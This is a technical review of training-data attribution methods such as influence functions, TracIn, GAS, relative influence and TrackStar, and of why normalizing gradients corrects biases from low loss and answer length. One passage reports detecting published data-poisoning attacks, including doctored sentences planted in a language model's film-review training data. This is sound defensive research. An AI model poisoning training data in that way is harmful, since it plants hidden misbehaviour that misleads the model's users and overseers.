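If high-loss examples crowd the top of an influence list, other examples must rank lower than they should. Hammoudeh and Lowd built a test with a known right answer by adding 150 MNIST images of the digit 0, all labelled as aeroplanes, to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. Networks trained on the photographs alone misclassified 47.5% of MNIST test images, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the 150 zeros added, networks classified every test zero as an aeroplane, so the added zeros, as a group, were clearly responsible.

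Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks on the combined data and used four existing methods to rank the training images for a test zero. They measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all 150 zeros rank above every photograph and about 0.015 if the order is random. TracIn did best when it scored every example at every saved checkpoint, but none of the methods consistently placed zeros in the top five. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although frogs are not in the predicted class.

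The zeros were so easy to learn that their losses were usually several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs, which made their gradients small too. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the "low-loss penalty". It affected influence functions most severely because they use only the final parameters, and the model had learned the zeros long before training ended. TracIn also covers early training, when the zeros still had substantial losses.

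Timing can also distort the scores from TracIn's original form, which credits an example only at the steps that used it. The median loss of the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude during the third pass through the data, so a zero used early in that pass received far more credit than an equivalent one used later. Scoring all examples at the same checkpoints avoids this.

A calculation shows why members of an influential group have low losses. Suppose a feature occurs in n identical training examples and nowhere else, and training minimises the sum of their logistic losses plus a penalty of w²/2 on the feature's weight w. At the minimum, the gradients of the losses and the penalty cancel, so n × e = w, where e is the size of each example's loss gradient with respect to w.

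| | One example | 150 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after training | 0.40 | 3.68 |
| Error of each example | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Change in weight if one example is removed | −0.40 | −0.005 |
| Change in weight if all are removed | −0.40 | −3.68 |

Each of the 150 copies has a gradient one-sixteenth as long as the lone example's, although together the copies raise the model's confidence in the label from 50% to 97.5%. The influence function correctly predicts that removing one copy would change the weight by −0.005, so the low scores are accurate for the removal of a single example. They are misleading only when read as a guide to which examples taught the model the label.

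Adding up the individual scores doesn't give the group's effect either. The 150 predictions sum to −0.80, while the true change is −3.68. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* reports that summed influence scores usually underestimate a group's effect in real data too, though they tend to rank groups in roughly the right order.

### Replacing gradients with unit vectors

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to divide every gradient by its norm before using it. Applied to TracIn at saved checkpoints, this gives a score they call gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS. Up to a constant factor,

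GAS(z, query) = Σₖ ηₖ × cos(∇L(query, θₖ), ∇L(z, θₖ))

with ηₖ and θₖ as in TracIn. Dividing by the training gradient's norm removes the low-loss penalty. Dividing by the query gradient's norm prevents checkpoints with a large query gradient from dominating the sum. These usually occur early in training, or when the model temporarily predicts a different label from its final one.

The same change works for influence functions. It is simpler than relative influence because it uses the norm of the original gradient and needs no extra calculation with the Hessian for each training example.

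In the experiment with the zeros, normalization increased the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times, and the top five examples for each normalized method were consistently zeros. GAS did best of these. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried dividing only by the slope of the loss with respect to the output, leaving the rest of the gradient's length unchanged. This scored 0.998, better than GAS, so the loss accounts for nearly all of the problem in this experiment.

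Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested GAS on four published attacks, in which someone adds a few training examples to make a model misclassify particular inputs. One attack hides 50 doctored sentences among about 67,000 sentences from film reviews. Another adds short bursts of noise to recordings of spoken digits. GAS found the added examples almost perfectly in both cases. In the film review attack, dividing by the full norm worked better than dividing by the slope of the loss alone. They attribute this to the language model's size (125 million parameters), which can make the other factor in the gradient vary a lot. So high loss is an important reason for long gradients in larger models, but not the only one.

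GAS combines two ideas, normalization and summing over checkpoints. A comparison with the cosine at the last checkpoint shows how much the second one adds. The ranges cover three attack patterns, four reviews and three pairs of classes respectively:

| Attack | Cosine at last checkpoint | GAS |
|---|---|---|
| Marks or noise added to photographs | 0.860–0.999 | 0.982–1.000 |
| Doctored film review sentences | 0.886–0.992 | 0.998–1.000 |
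| Subtly altered photographs | 0.604–0.837 | 0.888–0.962 |

The cosine at the final checkpoint already identifies the added examples well in the first two attacks. The extra checkpoints help most in the third attack, where the altered photographs align best with the target earlier in training.

### Normalizing each layer separately

Even after dividing by the overall norm, layers with much larger gradients than others dominate the cosine, just as a few coordinates dominated the similarity of hidden vectors. In an image network that Hammoudeh and Lowd examined, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's norm for an attacked image. On average, each parameter in these layers contributed more than 2,000 times as much to the norm as a parameter elsewhere.

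One solution is to divide each layer's part of the gradient by its own norm, so that every layer has equal weight. With GAS, this layer-by-layer version did best on one of the four attacks, the standard version did best on another, and the two performed similarly on the rest. The benefit was clearer for influence functions, where the layer-by-layer version improved on ordinary normalization by up to 3.5 times, because the approximate inverse-Hessian calculation can greatly inflate some layers.

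Normalizing each layer's gradient separately gives all layers equal weight, which is itself a choice. A layer may have a small gradient because changing it would hardly affect the prediction, and after normalization it counts as much as any other layer.

### Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

Planted examples are unusual because they form a tight group and the network learns them quickly. The low-loss penalty does the most damage under these conditions. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore ran a removal test on ordinary data. They pretrained a network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. They chose a query test image that such networks misclassified 10–20% of the time. They then ranked the training images with each method, removed a percentage from the top of the ranking, and fine-tuned 20 new networks on the rest. If the ranking is good,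 removing these images should make the networks misclassify the query more often.

On average over five pairs of classes with 30 trials each, the normalized version of every tested method did at least as well as the original at every percentage of data removed. Layer-by-layer normalization usually did best, though standard GAS did slightly better when a large share of the data was removed. For influence functions, the advantage of normalizing shrank as more data was removed, and performance levelled off once 10% was gone.

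This partly answers the objection about plausibility, because the test measures an effect on the model rather than how similar the images look. The original scores were also informative, since influence functions and both forms of TracIn clearly beat random removal. However, the test removes whole groups, so it favours methods that find many related examples. Its results do not contradict Koh and Liang's finding that the loss factor improves predictions about removing one example from a logistic regression model.

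Hammoudeh and Lowd caution that gradient size still matters: "large gradients have large influences on the model". They object that existing methods focus almost exclusively on it. Full normalization ignores size entirely, so an example with an error of one in a million can get the same score as an equally aligned example with an error of one half.

### Does the same thing happen in larger models?

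Other studies report the same pattern, though mostly without measuring it. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) used an image network of 800,000 parameters to find the training digits that most supported the classification of a 5. With normalized gradients, the top three were 5s in a similar handwriting style. Without normalization, a 4 mislabelled as an 8 ranked fifth. The paper suggests that some negative conclusions about influence functions may have come from omitting normalization.

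For language models, *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023) notes that examples with abnormally large gradients can dominate TracIn's results, and that normalized scores tend to retrieve examples closer in meaning. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) normalizes because these outliers would otherwise rank among the top results for many queries. Later papers still normalize. *Select or Project?* (2026) uses gradient cosine for the same reason, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* uses a score that is essentially GAS.

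The music models that Han and colleagues studied are an exception. They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 ten-second segments and scored every segment for 480 generated pieces. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from a segment's average over all the pieces, which is its global influence. If long gradients were the cause, gradient cosine should have reduced this share, but it made almost no difference:

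| Model | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-S | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| MusicGen-L | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| InspireMusic-Base | 36.0% | 35.9% |
| InspireMusic-1.5B | 40.3% | 40.1% |

If the scores were unrelated, the share would be about 0.2%. For the dot product, the rank correlation between a segment's global influence and its gradient norm was between −0.06 and 0.15. This may be because the segments' gradients were too similar in length to affect the ranking much, whereas the differences between the zeros and the photographs were enormous.

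Han and colleagues also removed the 3,000 segments with the highest global influence by dot product and fine-tuned the models again. In all four models, this reduced the average likelihood of the generated pieces more than removing 3,000 random segments did. The segments that ranked highly for almost every piece had a real, broad effect on the models, and their gradients were not especially long.

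## How does relative influence correct for size, and what does it cost?

Gradient cosine and GAS divide out the length of the training gradient, but a longer gradient does not always change the parameters more, because the inverse Hessian rescales some directions more than others. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) instead divides influence by the size of the example's effect on the model. The resulting score, relative influence, ranks training examples by how much each would move the loss on the query if all of them could change the model by the same small amount. Its two versions measure the change to the model in different ways.

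### Setting a limit on the change

Here g is the training gradient and q is the query gradient. Giving a training example a small extra weight ε changes the parameters by −εH⁻¹g and the query's loss by −ε × (q · H⁻¹g). Barshan and colleagues count helpful examples as positive, so in this section influence means q · H⁻¹g, without the minus sign of the earlier formula.

The first version lets the parameters move by a distance of at most δ:

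|ε| × ‖H⁻¹g‖ ≤ δ, and so |ε| ≤ δ / ‖H⁻¹g‖

The query's loss changes in proportion to ε, so it changes most when ε is at its limit:

largest change in query loss = δ × |q · H⁻¹g| / ‖H⁻¹g‖

Since δ is the same for every example, it doesn't affect the ranking. Examples are therefore ranked by their influence divided by ‖H⁻¹g‖, the norm of the inverse Hessian times the training gradient.

The second version limits how much the model's losses change. It applies to models that output probabilities and whose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. For these models, a matrix called the Fisher information, F, can stand in for the Hessian. F is the average of g′g′ᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of a gradient g′, where the average runs over the training inputs and over answers sampled from the model's own predictions. Reweighting the example changes the loss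 on any such input and answer by −ε × (g′ · F⁻¹g). Squaring this and averaging gives

average squared change in loss = ε² × g · F⁻¹FF⁻¹g = ε² × g · F⁻¹g

The last factor, g · F⁻¹g, is the example's influence on itself. Keeping the average squared change below δ² requires |ε| ≤ δ / √(g · F⁻¹g), so this version divides the influence by the square root of the example's self-influence. F and H approximately agree if the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs, and Barshan and colleagues found similar examples with either matrix.

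Both versions let the change in weight differ between examples. In the earlier logistic regression example, the outlier had an error of 0.95 and the close match an error of 0.01. If the Hessian affects their inputs equally, the close match's weight can change 95 times as much as the outlier's. Leave-one-out retraining changes every example's weight by the same 1/n, so relative influence doesn't estimate the effect of removing an example.

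### Four ways to divide out size

Both versions are also cosines, apart from a factor that depends only on the query and so doesn't affect the ranking. The first is the cosine between the query gradient and the change in the parameters. The second is the cosine between the two gradients after multiplying each by H^(−1/2), the matrix whose square is H⁻¹. The table compares both versions with plain gradient cosine and with the simpler approach, dividing influence by the raw gradient norm.

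| Score | Numerator | Divided by | Cosine between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | q · g | ‖g‖ | q and g |
| Influence over gradient norm | q · H⁻¹g | ‖g‖ | H⁻¹q and g |
| Relative influence, parameters limited | q · H⁻¹g | ‖H⁻¹g‖ | q and H⁻¹g |
| Relative influence, losses limited | q · H⁻¹g | √(g · H⁻¹g) | H^(−1/2)q and H^(−1/2)g |

Doubling g leaves all four scores unchanged, so relative influence, like gradient cosine, does not depend on the gradient's length at all. The scores differ only in which directions they favour. Suppose the loss curves four times as steeply along the first of two parameters as along the second, and the query's gradient is (2, 1). Three training examples have gradients (2, 1), (8, 1) and (1, 2), and the first is an exact copy of the query.

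| Score | Copy of the query, (2, 1) | (8, 1) | (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, not divided | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| Gradient cosine | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Influence over gradient norm, as a cosine | 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Relative influence, parameters limited | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Relative influence, losses limited | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Gradient cosine and the loss-limited score always give their highest score to an example whose gradient points in the same direction as the query's. The other two can rank something else above an exact copy of the query, which is awkward if the aim is to show a user a similar case. The difference may not matter much in practice, since Barshan and colleagues found that their two versions selected visually similar images.

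Relative influence takes more computation than ordinary influence because of its denominators. For ordinary influence, H⁻¹q can be computed once per query and reused for every training gradient, but the denominators require multiplying each training gradient by H⁻¹ separately. Barshan and colleagues split the Hessian into blocks that are easier to invert, which adds a further approximation, and calculated every denominator in advance so they could reuse it for all queries.

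### Do the lists become more varied?

Barshan and colleagues trained a logistic regression model on MNIST and a convolutional network with 24,234 parameters on CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they found the training image with the highest score. They then counted how many different training images ranked first for at least one test image, and averaged the probabilities the model gave to those training images' labels, where a low probability means a high loss.

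| Score | MNIST: distinct images | MNIST: mean probability | CIFAR-10: distinct images | CIFAR-10: mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 2,704 | 0.168 | 2,279 | 0.431 |
| Relative influence, parameters limited | 8,582 | 0.929 | 8,264 | 0.918 |
| Relative influence, losses limited | 8,776 | 0.938 | 8,336 | 0.931 |

The top five images for each query showed the same pattern. Influence functions filled the 50,000 places with 4,984 distinct images on MNIST and 4,869 on CIFAR-10, whereas the loss-limited score used 30,431 and 26,550.

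These figures show that a few badly fitted images no longer head most of the lists, but not that the replacements are relevant. Picking one of the 60,000 MNIST training images at random for each query would yield about 9,200 distinct images, more than either version of relative influence does. The higher probabilities follow partly from the formula, since dividing by the size of an example's effect removes the advantage of a high loss. Hanawa and colleagues' class tests did measure a kind of relevance, and in those tests relative influence did barely better than influence functions on CIFAR-10.

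Barshan and colleagues trained another network to classify surnames by language, then looked for the training names that led it to classify "Vasyukov" as Russian. Influence functions selected names such as Tokovoi and Bakai, which are Russian but which the network misclassified as Japanese. Giving such names more weight would push the network towards answering "Russian" in general. Relative influence selected Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other Russian names ending in "kov". The scores in this experiment covered only the network's last layer.

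A much simpler search could have found some of the replacements. On MNIST, 26–35% of the images chosen by relative influence were also among the query's nearest neighbours in raw pixel values. The overlap was only 2.6–5.6% for the CIFAR-10 network, where pixel similarity is a poorer guide to what an image contains.

### Removing the top example

Barshan and colleagues also did leave-one-out retraining on the MNIST logistic regression model. For 100 randomly chosen queries, they removed the top example according to each method, retrained the model with the same random seed, and measured the changes in the query's loss, in the parameters, and in the losses over the whole training set (as the square root of the sum of squared changes). The table gives means and standard errors.

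| Method | Change in query loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| Relative influence, parameters limited | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| Relative influence, losses limited | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

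Influence functions found examples with a larger average effect on the query, as expected, since they rank by predicted effect and ignore side effects. Relative influence may therefore be worse at finding the single most influential example, but this is uncertain because the gap of about 0.002 is smaller than the standard error of either mean. A query-by-query comparison would have been more precise, since all the methods used the same queries, but the paper gives only averages. The reduction in side effects is much clearer, as removing an example chosen by relative influence moved the parameters about a tenth as far as removing one chosen by influence functions.

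The examples chosen by relative influence had more effect on the query than its nearest neighbours did (0.0085 against 0.0048), but the difference is only about as large as its standard error if we treat the two means as independent. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly show that relative influence finds more influential images than a search for similar pixels.

The table also makes the trade-off look better than it was for a typical query. Dividing the first column by the second gives about 2.1 for the parameter-limited score and 0.27 for influence functions, a nearly eightfold advantage. When Barshan and colleagues calculated the ratio for each query and then averaged, they got 0.459 and 0.311, an advantage of about 1.5 times. That is modest for a score designed to maximise this ratio, and the standard errors are large (0.226 and 0.167). The advantage is probably smaller here because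 a few queries with large effects dominate the averages in the table.

Logistic regression is also the easiest case for influence functions, because the loss has a single minimum. Barshan and colleagues also checked the accuracy of ordinary influence in two neural networks, but they compared the side effects of the two scores only in logistic regression. They don't claim that relative influence is better for every purpose. They suggest that it would take a large user study to settle which examples people find more helpful, and someone looking for bad examples in a dataset may want to see both lists.

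### Relative influence in language models

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran a larger retraining experiment. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on sentences from Wikipedia and used the loss-limited score to find the sentences that supported each of 15 grammatical patterns. They set aside sentences that contained the pattern itself, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the training set), and retrained the models. For every pattern in every model, accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The median difference was about 12 percentage points.

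The selected sentences were also fairly specific to their patterns. Removing those chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other pattern by a median of only 0.3. Relative influence is meant to produce this specificity, but we can't tell how much the division contributed, because none of the comparison groups was chosen by ordinary influence. They were random sentences, sentences with similar words and direct examples of the pattern.

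TrackStar, which *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced, applies the loss-limited score to a model with eight billion parameters and its entire training collection of 365 million passages. It processes each gradient in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by the square root of its average squared value, which the optimizer has estimated during training. This stops a few parameters with habitually large gradients from dominating.
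2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R records which of the compressed entries tend to be large together across examples.
4. Divide by the norm.

The score is the dot product of the two processed gradients. The first and third steps, known as preconditioning, approximate multiplication by H^(−1/2). The score is therefore the last cosine in the table of denominators, computed with an approximate Hessian. The paper equates the final division with loss-limited relative influence.

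The third step also addresses a problem that dividing by the norm can't solve. The paper's queries follow templates, such as a person's name followed by "died in the city of:", so their gradients share a direction, and training passages that merely resemble the template can score high for many queries. To shrink about 1,000 of the components that the queries share, TrackStar mixes into R a second matrix calculated from the queries' gradients. R then no longer estimates only the training loss's curvature, so the match with relative influence is looser. *ARIA* (2026) found that, without such a correction, switching from the dot product to the cosine in music models changed which musical qualities the top examples seemed to share, but the rankings still didn't depend properly on the query.

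### What each part of TrackStar contributes

The paper tested versions of TrackStar on 5,415 facts, searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each one. The first measure is mean reciprocal rank, in which a fact scores 1 if a sentence stating it ranks first, 1/2 if the highest such sentence ranks second, and so on. The second measure is how much the probability of the correct answer rises when the finished model is trained for one more step on a retrieved sentence, averaged over the top ten sentences. BM25, included for comparison, is a standard search method that matches words and doesn't use the model.

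| Ranking | Mean reciprocal rank | Rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Cosine with optimizer correction (step 1) | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Cosine with R from training data (step 3) | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| Cosine with both corrections | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| TrackStar (both corrections, mixed R) | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
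| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52% |

Dividing by the norm made the largest difference, raising the first measure fourfold and nearly doubling the second. It mattered even more in a search of all 365 million training passages. There, the dot product with the optimizer correction scored 0.003 on the first measure and 0.04% on the second, and often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. The cosine scored 0.252 and 1.95%, and TrackStar scored 0.338 and 2.11%.

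The rise in the second measure is surprising because the one-step test doesn't penalise side effects. Relative influence favours examples with fewer side effects, even if they affect the query less, so ranking by the dot product should do at least as well on this test. The paper concludes that normalization must be removing noise, since examples with very long gradients had high scores but not the large effects that those scores predicted. The optimizer may also contribute. The paper's models train with Adafactor, which normally caps the size of each update, so a very long gradient would not produce a proportionally long step. If so, the cosine would reflect the effect of a training step in these models more closely than the dot product does.

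### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but training on the sentences it found raised the probability of the answer less than half as much as training on TrackStar's. Even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's choices. A method can therefore do well on one measure and poorly on the other, and normalizing the gradients doesn't remove this difference.

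Many of TrackStar's top passages match only part of the query. For the model's answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, TrackStar returned a passage about a professor called Alemayehu G. Mariam. The model may have based its answer on the first name. Across all queries, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer's name, and such passages could make the model more likely to give that answer to any question. However, in larger models and later in training, the passages that influenced an answer were more often ones that stated the fact.

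The one-step test has its own bias, however, because it measures what the model could still learn at the end of training, which may differ from what originally taught it the fact. TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 1.42% for facts the model got wrong and by 0.69% for facts it already got right. Gradient scores at the final parameters also estimate what another training step would do, so the test favors them over BM25.

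### Short and repetitive passages

Dividing by the norm can also rank the wrong examples too high. Suppose a passage has 16 sentences whose gradients all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and one of them points in the same direction as the query's gradient. The passage's gradient is the sum of these 16 gradients.

| Training example | Norm | Dot product with a query gradient of length 1 | Cosine |
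|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant sentence alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The relevant sentence and 15 unrelated ones | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| The relevant sentence repeated 16 times | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |

To first order, a plain gradient step on the mixed passage helps the query exactly as much as a step on the sentence alone. The passage has a lower cosine because training on it also teaches the model 15 other things. Relative influence is meant to penalise such side effects, but the penalty favours fragments over full passages that contain the same information. Repetition avoids the penalty because it makes the gradient longer without changing its direction. One of TrackStar's top results for a question about language was a web page that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in" over and over.

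Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found signs of this preference for fragments. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that support particular facts or grammatical patterns, then checked whether three normalized scores could recover those sentences. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for a fact were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the normalization, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text, but they have no unnormalized ranking to confirm it.

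Their comparison does show that the treatment of the Hessian still matters after the gradients' lengths are removed. Gradient cosine, which has no Hessian correction, was the weakest of the three methods throughout. TrackStar did best on facts, while K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in more detail, did best on all four grammatical patterns. Even so, at most 35% of the top ten sentences for a fact contained both names involved.

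### How much does normalization change a ranking?

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods, including raw gradients and gradients divided by their norms. They fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents in each of the 35 combinations. For every pair of methods, they tested whether the same documents are similar to one another under both, whether the two full rankings for a query correlate, and whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents the other will rank higher.

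Raw and normalized gradients agreed closely on the first and third questions. But correlations between full rankings within the gradient-based family were moderate at best, and those with a Hessian-corrected score were negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

The second and third questions are more closely related than that suggests. The prediction test fits a single weight to the difference between two scores, so for any one query its accuracy is essentially the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. Agreement on 80% of pairs corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.6, which leaves room for many changes near the top of the list. If the two methods put most pairs in opposite orders, the weight turns negative and the accuracy is still high.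 This may help to explain the negligible correlations with the Hessian-corrected score, since its formula includes a minus sign.

The close agreement on which documents are similar suggests that no small group had enormously long gradients, because those documents would have dominated the raw comparison. The gradients also came from LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Normalization could reorder the list much more in a training collection that mixes short sentences with 2,000-token passages, as it did for TrackStar. Schoenegger and Roth did not test which ranking was more accurate.

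## What besides high loss makes a training gradient large?

Two examples with equally high loss can have gradients of very different sizes. In language models, gradient size also depends on the length of the answer. In image generators, it depends on the amount of noise that training adds to the picture, and in reinforcement learning, on the size of the reward. The optimizer then rescales the gradient before changing any weights, so a large gradient doesn't always mean a large change to the model.

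### Why short answers have long gradients

Fine-tuning a language model on a prompt and its answer usually minimises the average loss over the answer's tokens. The example's gradient is then the average of the tokens' gradients. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71.

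Suppose every token's gradient has length 1. If the gradients are all perpendicular to each other, their average over T tokens has length 1/√T. Tokens in the same text usually have something in common, so the table also covers a case where all the gradients share a component of length 0.5 and the remainders are perpendicular.

| Tokens in the answer | Norm, nothing shared | Norm, with shared component | Cosine with the shared direction |
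|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

If the query's gradient has length 1 and lies along the shared direction, the dot product is 0.5 regardless of the answer's length. Short answers get their advantage from the part of the gradient that isn't shared. A one-token answer whose gradient points in the same direction as the query's scores 1, whereas a 100-token answer cannot score above 0.51. In a large collection, some short answers will have gradients that closely match almost any query's by chance, and these rank highest.

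The effect depends on averaging the token losses. If training sums them instead, longer texts tend to have larger gradients. In the previous section, the gradient for the passage of 16 unrelated sentences had a norm of 4 because it was a sum. If it were an average, its norm would be 0.25.

### What happened when LESS used dot products

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *LESS* while choosing fine-tuning data. From about 270,000 examples in four collections, they wanted to pick the 5% that would most improve Llama-2-7B on a particular test, given only a few sample questions. Average answer length ranged from 31 to 213 tokens across the collections, and the norm of an example's gradient fell strongly as the answer got longer.

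They compared selection by dot product with selection by cosine on three tests. The model must give the letter of the right option in MMLU, a short extract from a passage in TydiQA, and a chain of reasoning followed by an answer in BBH.

| Test | Score: random 5% | Score: dot product | Score: cosine | Average length: random | Average length: dot product | Average length: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
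| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 105.4 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 105.4 | 19.7 | 44.4 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 105.4 | 19.0 | 101.2 |

The dot product picked very short examples for all three tests, and training on them gave slightly worse results on average than training on random examples. Selecting by cosine beat random selection by about three points, so LESS uses the cosine.

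Xia and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on short answers doesn't learn to write long ones. This fits the BBH result, where the examples selected by cosine were five times as long as those selected by dot product. It doesn't explain the MMLU result, where the cosine selections were nearly as short as the dot product's and the score still rose by 2.9 points. Short examples may suit a test whose answers are single letters, so using the cosine must also have improved the selection among short examples.

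They attribute the preference for short answers to scoring whole sequences, when only some tokens in an answer help with the target task, and say it is "not a failure of the influence formulation". Selecting individual tokens would be better, but computing a gradient for each one takes too much computation. They also sketch a theory much like the table above, with a shared component plus random noise for each token, but doubt that the noise is independent because the tokens in a text are related.

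The dot product may even score short answers accurately. If training averages the loss within each example, each token of a two-token answer has 100 times the weight of a token in a 200-token answer, and a plain gradient step on the short answer tends to move the parameters further. If training averages over all the tokens in a batch, long answers count for more, and a score based on each example's average gradient understates their effect. The LESS experiment doesn't show which score better predicts the change in loss, because it measures test performance after fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues found that a lower loss on the sample questions didn't always go with higher accuracy.

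### How quickly does the norm fall with length?

In *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation*, Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. At each checkpoint, they measured the correlation between an example's gradient norm and the number of tokens in its answer. The correlation was consistently negative throughout fine-tuning on four datasets, meaning that shorter answers tended to have larger gradients. They too switched from the dot product to cosine similarity.

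*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents GRACE, a method for predicting which large model will be the best teacher for a small one. It uses the small model's gradients on the teachers' answers to mathematics problems. When these gradients were averaged over an answer's tokens, their norm fell roughly in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of tokens. By that rule, the averaged gradient for a 1,000-token answer has a third of the norm of the one for a 10-token answer, whereas it would have a tenth if the token gradients were perpendicular to each other.

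The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a theoretical analysis by Wang and colleagues in which the norm declines more steeply. It shrinks as a power of the length T, which is eventually faster than 1/log T. *ClusterUCB* (2025) follows Wang and colleagues in normalizing gradients to counter "selection length bias".

Panigrahi and colleagues offer an explanation other than cancellation, suggesting that long answers contain a larger share of unimportant tokens, which contribute little to the gradient and lower the average. If those tokens are unimportant because the model already predicts them well, then long answers have smaller gradients partly because their average loss is lower. Comparing long and short answers with the same average loss would help to separate the effects of length and loss.

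GRACE multiplies each gradient by the logarithm of the answer's length instead of dividing by the norm. This removes the average effect of length on gradient size but keeps other differences in size. For a student Llama model with one billion parameters, the average squared norm after this correction had an absolute rank correlation of 0.55 with performance after training. Large gradients were a bad sign, because they suggested that the teacher's answers didn't suit the student. The full GRACE score, which also uses the gradients' directions, reached 0.86.

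However, the correction may not fully remove the effect of length. Google's Gemma models gave the shortest answers, averaging 138 to 167 tokens on one set of problems, compared with 212 to 332 for the other teachers. The corrected gradient norms for Gemma's answers were still very high, which Panigrahi and colleagues attribute to the answers being short. But the logarithm changes so slowly that halving a 280-token answer alters the correction by only 12%. Much of the remaining difference could therefore come from the style of the answers or from the low probability the student assigns to them.

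### Does the cosine remove the effect of length?

Dividing by the norm gives all gradients the same magnitude, but averaging over tokens can also change a gradient's direction. In the table of token gradients, the cosine with the shared direction rises from 0.50 for one token to 0.99 for a hundred. Long answers therefore get higher cosine scores when the query's gradient points along that direction.

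*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) looked for a length effect on the query side by comparing LESS's cosine scores across seven target tasks. Tasks with shorter answers tended to receive higher scores. The correlation between answer length and score was −0.769, leaving out one task that didn't fit the pattern. The paper proposes that averaging over tokens might bias the gradient's direction as well as its size.

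The evidence for this is weak. A correlation that strong among six unrelated points would arise by chance about 7% of the time, even without accounting for the omitted seventh point. Across individual questions, the correlation was only −0.083, and no task showed a clear negative trend among its own questions. The simple model of shared and random components also predicts the opposite direction. The tasks differ in subject and format as well, and either could explain the scores.

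Differences between tasks still affect data selection, whatever their cause. LESS gives each training example its highest score across several target tasks, so more examples are selected for tasks with generally high scores. The paper's own method, BIDS, first rescales the scores for each target question to a common range. With Llama-3-8B and 10% of the data, random selection averaged 44.9 on seven tests. Rescaling raised the average from 45.0 to 45.6, and a further step that favours neglected tasks raised it to 46.0.

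### Noise levels in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. To train one, developers add noise to an image at a randomly chosen level and adjust the network to reconstruct the original. Each training image therefore has a different gradient at every noise level.

In *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted TracIn to diffusion models, scoring each training image at the noise level that training had happened to use for it. In a model trained on 10,000 paintings and prints, gradients tended to be larger at noisier levels. The same pattern appeared when they varied only the noise level for a given image, so differences between images did not cause it.

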